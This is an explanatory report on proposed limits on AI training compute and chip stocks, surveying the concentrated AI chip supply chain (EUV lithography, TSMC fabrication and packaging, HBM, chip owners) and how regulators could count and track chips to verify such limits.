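# How far limits on AI compute depend on a concentrated chip supply chain

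## What do limits on AI compute restrict, and how are AI chips made and used?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A limit on compute is a rule that keeps this power below a set amount, usually in the hope of delaying systems that the rule's supporters think are too dangerous to build. Training adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers inside a neural network through a very long series of calculations. Limits target compute because models trained with more calculations have generally performed better. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide halt to the largest training runs, cites an estimate that the computing power behind top models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years.

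Many supporters of limits would rather restrict what a system can do than how much calculation went into it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point, but adds that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. It uses the amount of calculation as a proxy because that can be known in advance. On the historical trend it cites, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, so a threshold that fits one year is too loose the next. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold regularly.

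The EU AI Act and a former US executive order both set such thresholds. They attached duties to training above a certain size but did not prohibit it.

### Run caps and stock limits

Proposals to go further take two main forms. A run cap sets the most computation that one training run may use. A stock limit applies to AI chips, the processors that companies such as Nvidia and Google build for AI calculations. It can restrict how many chips firms produce, how many one party holds, or how many anyone gathers in one cluster, a group of chips that work together.

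Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the chipmaking countries agree on production quotas and divide them among their manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled substances. Scher and colleagues would let the council that runs their proposed treaty cap total annual output at a level that replaces ageing chips and permits modest growth. They worry that a country could stockpile chips while in the treaty, leave, and then train a dangerous system before anyone can respond. A production limit would not affect chips already in service, which typically keep working for a few years.

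A limit on holdings applies to the buyer. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe export rules with a quota for each buyer, so even an approved customer could buy only a limited number of chips. Existing US export controls on AI chips have a related effect on particular countries.

A limit on cluster size restricts how much compute can be concentrated in one cluster, but not the total amount. Regulators could cap the number of chips that may communicate with each other, or they could cap the bandwidth between chips, the rate at which they exchange data, because the chips in a large run have to exchange results constantly. Scher and colleagues propose a less strict treaty, under which any cluster above a small size would have to be in a declared facility with inspectors present, but could be of any size there. They define a cluster broadly, counting chips together if they share a site, if the links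 between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on one job.

### Counting operations

Both kinds of rule depend on two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP counts measure how much calculation a training run has used. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast hardware can calculate.

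Because chips differ in speed, most writers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that cost around $30,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵. The same chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues' treaty therefore counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower their count by using fewer bits. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that slow memory or slow links between chips can leave much of a chip's rated speed unused, but they judge these factors too variable to trigger a rule.

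The two units meet in a simple product:

operations in a run = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer trains a model for 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, on 20,000 H100-equivalents, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 50% utilisation. The run uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which this cluster would reach in 23 days.

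A run cap limits the total compute of a training run, the left-hand side of the equation. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to stop after 28 hours, and with a cap of 10²⁷, only after more than three years. The cap does not limit how many chips the developer owns. In the same 116 days, the cluster could complete a hundred separate runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, all legal, or spend the time on inference, which means running finished models for users.

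A stock limit restricts the number of chips but not how long they run. If a rule cut the cluster to 10,000 chips, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still finish, but in 232 days instead of 116. Hardware limits delay large runs more than they forbid them, although a long enough delay has much the same effect. Limits on chips and on training compute can support each other, as the monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents set by Scher and colleagues shows. They calculate that 16 H100s, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the treaty's reporting threshold, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the prohibited level. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore pass the first threshold in about a week, but not the second for two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which keeps nearly all hobbyists below the monitoring threshold.

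### The thresholds in four proposals

Calls for a worldwide cap on training compute are a few years old. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that governments prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Later proposals have set caps both above and below GPT-4's estimated size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that four name a compute threshold. These are the proposals by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*, 2025), and Aguirre, whose essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building smarter-than-human general AI.

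| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training needs a licence or monitoring above | Rule on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

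The strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit training runs of a size that developers have already carried out many times. They count between 50 and 100 models above that line as of mid-2025, and estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because people could go on using these models, the treaty would also limit further training of any model that predates it to 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed all of these models.

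The draft treaty confirms the table's figures for Scher and colleagues, but the rows for Al Ramiah and colleagues and for Aguirre need some care. Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite than their row suggests. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny, which is weaker than a prohibition. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the group may have intended the firmer reading. Aguirre wants hard limits on computation in both training and operation, so that AI systems neither become too powerful nor run too fast. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the output of about 100,000 H100s, applies to how quickly a system may run, so a company could own more chips than that without breaking it.

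Most of these plans combine a run cap with some rule on hardware. The row for Al Ramiah and colleagues contains only a run cap, but their text also calls for production quotas, quotas for buyers and limits on cluster size. Caps on chip production are less common. Koopmanschap and Barten find them in two of the eight proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Scher and colleagues, and their comparison of thresholds contains no figure for annual chip output. Almost all the numbers in the debate are about runs and clusters.

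### From a design to a rented data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use electronic design automation software to lay out an AI chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the calculations. They also license some ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Many chip designers own no factory, so they send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs in a plant called a fab.

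The fab works on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the chip. Lithography machines use light to transfer the circuit pattern from a plate called a photomask to a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Advanced fabs use both immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, whose light has a much shorter wavelength and prints finer patterns. One EUV machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons. After each printing step, other machines etch material away, deposit new layers, implant charged atoms and heat the wafer, while inspection tools check for faults. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer until the circuits are complete.

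Training large models requires memory that can deliver data as fast as the processor calculates. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Memory manufacturers make these stacks on separate production lines. AI chips also differ from phone processors, which may be made in similar fabs, because they have large amounts of HBM and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could use these features to tell the two apart.

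Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC calls its version CoWoS. However many processors a fab makes, nobody can sell them as AI chips until packaging capacity and memory are available for them. Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as constraints on the supply of AI chips. A production limit could therefore apply at several points, and counting wafers would give a different result from counting finished units.

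After testing, server makers mount the packages in machines that often hold eight chips each. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the size at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Operators install the servers in a data centre, connect them with fast network links and supply power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously. The largest AI data centres of 2025 housed hundreds of thousands of chips, and a leading model could occupy them for months.

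The company that owns AI chips is often not the one that uses them. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, use some of their capacity themselves and rent out the rest as cloud computing. A developer can therefore carry out a very large training run without owning any AI chips, and a building that hosts training for one customer may run chatbots for another. A limit on chip holdings that counted only ownership would miss developers who rent. Cloud providers could help enforce a cap on training runs, because they are often well placed to see how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

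### The claim that a few firms make compute governable

A few companies control each of these stages, and the literature's main argument for governing AI through compute rests on this concentration. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave an early and influential statement of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard for governments to restrict because they are intangible and people can copy them without depriving anyone else of them. Compute, they argued, has four properties that make it easier to govern. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Computing power is quantifiable. Finally, AI chips have an "extremely concentrated supply chain", in which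 a small number of actors dominate steps such as design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

Later proposals rely heavily on the last of these properties, the concentrated supply chain. Aguirre writes that his caps could feasibly be verified and enforced through the existing supply chain because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "simple" to stop the production of new AI chips, and says fairly minimal monitoring of a few key suppliers would prevent secret production. For chips already in use, it relies instead on finding data centres by their size, heat and electricity demand, and on inspecting them. Concentration among manufacturers therefore most directly affects limits on new chips, while a cap on training runs also depends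 on who operates existing chips.

Sastry and colleagues were more cautious than some who have since relied on the argument. They did not recommend particular policies, and said they disagreed among themselves about which would be desirable. The obstacles they listed included progress in algorithms and hardware, and the incentive that controls give people to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

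## Which firms and countries control each stage of the AI chip supply chain?

The number of firms in control varies widely by stage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes every EUV lithography machine, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and dozens own AI chips. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of four equal firms has an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

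Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used 2025 market figures to calculate the index for much of the AI supply chain. Most of the table below comes from those figures. The share for advanced logic, the processor part of an AI chip, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips companies make and own. The last row comes from Epoch AI's data on chip owners.

| Stage | Leading firms | Share in 2025 | HHI | Home of the leading firms |
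|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | About 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | About 90% | No figure | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100% together, about 57% for the largest | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | About 86% | No figure | United States |
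| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 1,410 | United States |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% together | No figure | United States |

### Machines, fabs, packaging and memory

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Logic fabs use them for their newest processes, or "nodes", which are labeled 5 nm, 3 nm and so on, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. Memory makers buy them too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), memory is so scarce that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Because an EUV machine can print wafers for years after delivery, fabs would mainly lose the ability to expand if ASML stopped selling. Existing fabs could continue at about their present rate for as long as someone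 maintained the equipment.

Analysts estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the world's advanced logic chips. Samsung and Intel run the main competing fabs. Epoch AI warns that the 90% figure may include the older 7 nm node, which the current leading AI chips no longer use, and it uses a range of 85 to 95% for 5 nm and below. Epoch AI also estimates how many wafers TSMC makes by dividing TSMC's published revenue for each node by a likely price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated 385,000 for the same quarter, and its figures for the other quarters of 2025 were also somewhat lower than Epoch AI's.

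TSMC also packages most AI chips. The 90% share in the table comes from the market research firm TrendForce. The other 10% presumably represents similar processes at other firms, or work that TSMC passes on to them. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on trade reports. These put capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, almost a fivefold rise. They forecast 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026.

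SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all the HBM in Akimitsu's figures, which come from Counterpoint Research. The concentration index of 4,174 fits a market where the largest firm has 57% and the other two split the rest about equally. Micron estimated the whole market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. All three makers have effectively sold out their supply, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027.

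### Why packaging and memory identify AI chips better than wafers do

Fabs that make AI processors also make processors for phones, PCs and network equipment. Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's logic, memory and packaging supply that went into AI chips in 2025. It took the number of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon from financial filings and analysts' reports, and added Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by the amount of each component in it, then divided by world supply. Epoch AI also accounted for the weeks between making each component and selling the finished chip, and ran a simulation that drew uncertain inputs, such as wafer prices and the proportion of faulty chips, from ranges of values.

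The four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Epoch AI's fuller model of May 2026 shows a similarly large gap between logic and the other two components. In that model, the designers' share of logic is about 11%, their share of CoWoS fell to roughly 80–85% as TSMC expanded, and they took nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025.

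A regulator who counted advanced wafers would mostly be counting wafers for phone and computer chips. For its 2025 calculation, Epoch AI put world supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, of which AI chips used 12%, or about 400,000. Halving AI chip output would therefore cut the total by only about 200,000 wafers, or 6%, and outsiders can't measure the total precisely enough to detect that reliably. If TSMC has 95% of world capacity instead of 85%, the estimate of world supply falls by about a tenth.

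A cap on total wafers would also leave AI companies plenty of room to grow. By outbidding phone makers for fab capacity, they could double their share of logic from 12% to 24% and make twice as many AI chips from the same number of wafers. They have no comparable room in packaging and HBM, where AI chips already take most of the supply. This weakness would matter less if inspectors could read a fab's order book and pick out the AI designs. It may also shrink, since Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm node, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced logic over the next few years.

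One drawback of HBM as a point of control is that buyers can store it. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before new US export restrictions took effect. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' production didn't account for about 38% of HBM supply that quarter. The remainder may include HBM in other designers' chips, unused supply and errors in the model, but its size is consistent with reports of Chinese stockpiling. Buyers can package stored stacks with processors later, so a count of current HBM production would miss them.

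The two components also differ in cost. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Packaging made up 15% and logic 13%. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to show why such shares matter:

percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of the cost × percentage rise in the input's price

If TSMC raised its packaging price by 50%, the component cost of an AI chip would rise by about 7.5%. The selling price would rise by a smaller percentage because it also includes the designer's margin. But most AI chips could not be made without TSMC's packaging. Governments that wanted to restrict AI chips through packaging would have to limit how much of it is available, because a tax would barely affect buyers.

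### Who designs AI chips

Analysts estimate Nvidia's share at 86%, probably by sales revenue. Its share of computing power must be smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, add up to almost 4 million H100-equivalents (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). That is about a fifth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, so Nvidia cannot have much more than 80%. Google has mostly used its TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud, but its partner Broadcom plans to sell them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

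The other large designers are Amazon (which designs Trainium chips), AMD and China's Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that these companies, together with Nvidia and Google, account for the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips but make far fewer. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Broadcom works with Google on the design of its TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's design work. Three firms sell 74% of the design software, and that market has an HHI of 2,030.

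Estimates of how many chips companies build for themselves can change a lot. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its figure for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, after switching from inferences about one large Amazon data centre to volumes Amazon had disclosed.

### Who owns them

Five American hyperscalers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25%. An earlier version of the data, which is still cited, put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. It was lower mainly because Epoch AI's model had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI (2026) corrected the mistake on 15 April.

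Nvidia does not publish how much each customer buys, so the ownership figures combine several kinds of evidence. Nvidia regularly tells investors that large cloud companies bring in around half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among individual companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. It assumes that Google and Amazon own all the chips they design. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, including some chips still in transit or awaiting installation. Around 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and around 12 million if it takes six.

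Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but these figures are in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, not physical chips. The hyperscalers own 14.3 million, or 71% of the world total. The rest of the 15.7 million belongs to CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI (852,000), and Elon Musk's AI company xAI (550,000), the two other companies that Epoch AI tracks by name. CoreWeave had only about 520,000 physical chips, but many were newer and faster models. A limit on the number of chips would therefore treat CoreWeave quite differently from a limit on computing power. Epoch AI also compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed.

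The seven named companies own about 78% of the computing power. Of the other 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to China, without naming the buyers, and lists 3.36 million under "Other". Much of "Other" probably belongs to smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. "Other" also overlaps with what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, projects that national governments promote and companies usually own. Sovereign AI brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

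Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Its official purchases and Huawei's chips amount to just over 5% of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022. Including the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%.

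The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' share of new Nvidia sales to 53%.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the named owners because they rent almost all their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the total in operation, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. These estimates are more tentative than the ownership figures. Capacity can also pass from one company to another without any chips moving. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has published separate estimates of who uses the compute since September 2026,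 accompanied by *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Concentration by firm, by place and by jurisdiction

The claim that a few firms control AI chips can refer to concentration by firm, place or jurisdiction. Concentration by firm is about how many companies would have to cooperate with a rule. Concentration by place is about where the plants or data centres are, which determines where inspectors would have to go and what a war or an earthquake could interrupt. Concentration by jurisdiction is about which governments can give the companies orders.

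Google and Amazon have made chip design less concentrated among firms because they can equip data centres with their own processors. An order to Nvidia to stop selling would not affect Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. But both companies, like Nvidia, rely on TSMC for fabrication and packaging, so an order to TSMC would stop almost all of the three companies' supply. The US government can regulate all three designers because they are American, although their chips come from Taiwan.

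The gap between concentration by firm and by country is wider for ownership of AI computing power. Google holds 25%, Meta holds 11%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold about 35%, with none of the three holding more than Google. The HHI by firm therefore cannot be much above 1,500, which US agencies would not call highly concentrated. By home country it is at least 6,000, because the seven named companies are all American and together hold 78%. Akimitsu found a similar pattern among the organisations that develop leading AI models, with an index of about 490 by organisation in 2025 and more than 5,000 by country in 2026.

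These ownership figures do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI does not track their location, and American hyperscalers fairly often build data centres abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the performance in its dataset of large systems to the United States and 15% to China. China's 15% is much higher than its 5% share of ownership, but the two sources cover different chips at different dates. Locating chips is also harder than identifying their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had matched only 15% of world AI computing power to particular buildings, although it had looked only for large ones.

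Chip fabrication is concentrated by firm, location and government authority. Akimitsu puts 92% of leading-edge logic production in Taiwan, citing a 2021 report that predates TSMC's production of advanced chips in Arizona. The Arizona plant spreads production across two places and gives the US government direct authority over one of them, but it doesn't change TSMC's market share. Three firms based in two countries make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron, the American one, makes much of its memory in Asia.

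Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated stages because they are under foreign or state control, which leaves export controls and industrial policy. This is true for American regulators, but ASML is subject to EU competition law. A limit on compute would not depend on antitrust law, but it would need the cooperation of the governments with authority over the companies. For EUV machines, advanced logic, packaging and HBM, these are mainly those of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Taiwan, the most important of them for fabrication, is not a member of the United Nations, which would complicate its place in any treaty.

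Further up the chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

### Which stages are hardest to replace

Market shares are a poor guide to how hard a supplier is to replace. Gallium has an HHI of 9,804, higher than packaging or HBM, yet Akimitsu points out that it is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, with no deposits of its own, and that China's dominance comes from having built the refining capacity. Other countries could build refineries too. A better test is how much time and skill outsiders would need to do without the present leaders. By that test, the following order seems reasonable:

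1. EUV lithography. There is no second supplier to expand, and makers of both advanced logic and memory depend on ASML's machines.
2. Advanced logic. Samsung and Intel have working fabs, but only about a tenth of world capacity is outside TSMC. A newcomer would have to build a fab and obtain EUV machines or find a way around them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity.
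3. High-bandwidth memory. Three firms know how to make it at scale, so losing one would not end production. But all three have sold out, and even customers willing to finance new lines expect to wait.
4. Advanced packaging. TSMC's share is higher than that of any memory maker, and nobody else matches its scale or yield, the proportion of units that work. Its capacity nevertheless grew almost fivefold in two years, which suggests that the equipment is available to a firm with the skill to use it.
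5. Chip design. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei already produce alternatives to Nvidia's chips in large numbers.
6. Ownership and cloud services. A company with enough money can buy chips and open a data centre, as dozens of small cloud firms have done.

The order changes if we ask who could stop production within months. The fabs outside TSMC make very roughly 330,000 advanced wafers a year, and the four large designers used about 400,000 in 2025. If TSMC stopped making AI processors, its competitors could in principle cover much of the shortfall by turning away all their other customers, once the designers had adapted their chips to a different process. Packaging has no such reserve, because TSMC owns about 90% of capacity and AI chips already use most of it. HBM has none either, because the two smaller makers have no spare output to replace SK Hynix's. For a sudden halt, packaging and memory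 rank above logic, and EUV machines rank near the bottom because a halt in their supply would take years to reduce chip output.

The third and fourth places in the list are the least certain. TSMC had years of experience to draw on when it expanded packaging, so its success may be weak evidence of how quickly a competitor could do the same.

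## What does a limit on chip stocks need from chipmakers and their suppliers?

To hold the world's AI chips to a fixed number, regulators would have to keep a running account of them:

chips in existence = chips already sold + new chips − retired chips

Regulators would need records from several kinds of company to count the stock of AI chips. Nvidia and the other designers know what they have sold, TSMC and the memory makers know what they are producing, and data-centre owners know what they have scrapped. The count would be wrong if anyone made AI chips without the regulators' knowledge, so regulators would also need some control over the machines that a new fab has to buy.

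Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that developers can increasingly train one model across many sites, that covert data centres may be hard to find, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would count the chips once, by visiting owners who declare them or by monitoring fabs, and then have to keep watching them. Security cameras could do this today. Future chips could also reveal their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. But an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security first.

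### Counting the chips already sold

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give each government 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Governments would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network links, and update it at least every 90 days. Under the timetable in an appendix, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they could take two years to track down the rest. Owners of small clusters would therefore have to declare them long before anyone could check that they had all done so. Scher and colleagues still expect governments to register most chips quickly, because the vast majority are in relatively few large facilities.

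This census depends most on Nvidia's sales records. AMD, Intel, Huawei and newer designers such as Cerebras and Groq would have to open theirs too, as would server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. Authorities could then look for buyers who declared fewer chips than they had bought over the past few years. If the sellers refused, authorities would have little beyond the owners' declarations, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

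Even complete sales records name only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records. Because Huawei is a Chinese company, American inspectors would depend on Beijing for its records, and so for much of the count of China's chips.

### What a 1% error would leave

Suppose the census found 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. The missing 1% would be

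0.01 × 20,200,000 = 202,000 H100-equivalents

At the 2025 price of an H100, that is about $6 billion of hardware. Run together at 50% utilisation, the chips would perform about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, in under three hours, and GPT-4's estimated training compute in a little over two days. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest cap in the debate, would take about 115 days. The same chips would make more than 12,000 clusters of 16, a size the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

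These figures follow from an assumed error and do not estimate how many chips anyone has hidden. They also describe the worst case, in which one party could use all the missed chips at once. Clerical mistakes would be scattered over thousands of owners, so nobody could do that. A government that concealed a single facility could use every chip in it, but a regulator looking only at the total could not distinguish the two cases.

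An error of 1% would be a good result by present standards. Epoch AI accidentally counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, an error of about 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers who use public information cannot account for something like a million H100-equivalents, which is also about 5%. Inspectors with access to sales records should do better, but nobody has tried such a count.

Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. With twice as many chips in the world, the same 1% error would leave 404,000 chips unmonitored. If regulators counted every new chip correctly, the number missed in the census could only shrink as those chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with complete control over new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when an agreement starts.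 Over a decade, counting new chips would therefore matter more than the census.

### Checking wafers against memory and packages

TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have to supply most of the figures for new chips. Each finished AI chip uses a known number of processors and a known number of HBM stacks, so their figures should agree:

finished chips = wafers × good processors per wafer ÷ processors per chip = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

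Suppose a chip has one processor and six memory stacks, and TSMC gets 50 good processors from each wafer. Then 2,000 wafers supply enough processors for 100,000 chips, which also need 600,000 stacks and 100,000 places on the packaging line. If TSMC hid some chips by reporting only 49 good processors per wafer and 98,000 finished chips, its two figures would be consistent with each other. But 98,000 chips need only 588,000 stacks, and the memory makers would have reported delivering 600,000. The 12,000 extra stacks are enough for the 2,000 missing chips.

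The discrepancy might have an innocent explanation, such as memory stacks spoiled in packaging or still held in a warehouse. Inspectors would therefore have to count stored components, see faulty ones before anyone destroyed them, and allow for the weeks between making the memory and finishing the chip.

Without the memory makers, this check would largely disappear. TSMC makes most of the processors and does most of the packaging, so two of the three counts would come from its books. To find the false report in the example, inspectors would have to measure the fab's yield themselves, and they would need to know the yield to within half a processor per wafer to keep the error below 1%. Samsung makes both processors and HBM, so regulators would have fewer independent figures for a chip it made largely by itself.

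The check would also require the chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD to disclose how much HBM each model uses. A regulator who assumed six stacks per chip when a new model used eight would overestimate the number of chips by a third. The memory count would miss any chip that worked without HBM. The opening census would also have to include HBM that buyers had already stored.

### Following chips from sale to scrap

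Regulators also need to know where chips go after they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, at home or abroad. Their treaty's technical body would approve each transfer and could send someone to observe it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have manufacturers give every advanced chip a cryptographic identifier, either in its hardware or linked to its firmware, and record each owner, transfer and declared use in a central database. Designers would have to add the identifiers, server makers and cloud companies would have to report their transactions, and customs officers would check shipments. If resellers did not take part, the database would show only where each chip went first.

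Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that AI chips are harder to track than satellites, whose ownership and deployment the operator Intelsat tracks worldwide, because manufacturers produce millions of AI chips a year and anyone can carry one. Scher and colleagues accept a gap in tracking small quantities of chips. They would ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, partly because they expect few chips to remain outside clusters after the census.

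A limit has to track retired chips as carefully as new ones. If the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents lasted five years each, owners would retire about 4 million a year. If owners falsely reported 5% of those as destroyed, they would hide another 200,000 every year, as many as in the 1% example. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, even a broken chip would count as working until the technical body had supervised and certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. The hyperscalers own most of the chips, so accounting for retired chips depends more on them than on any manufacturer. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give smaller owners a reason to hand them in.

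### Control over chipmaking equipment

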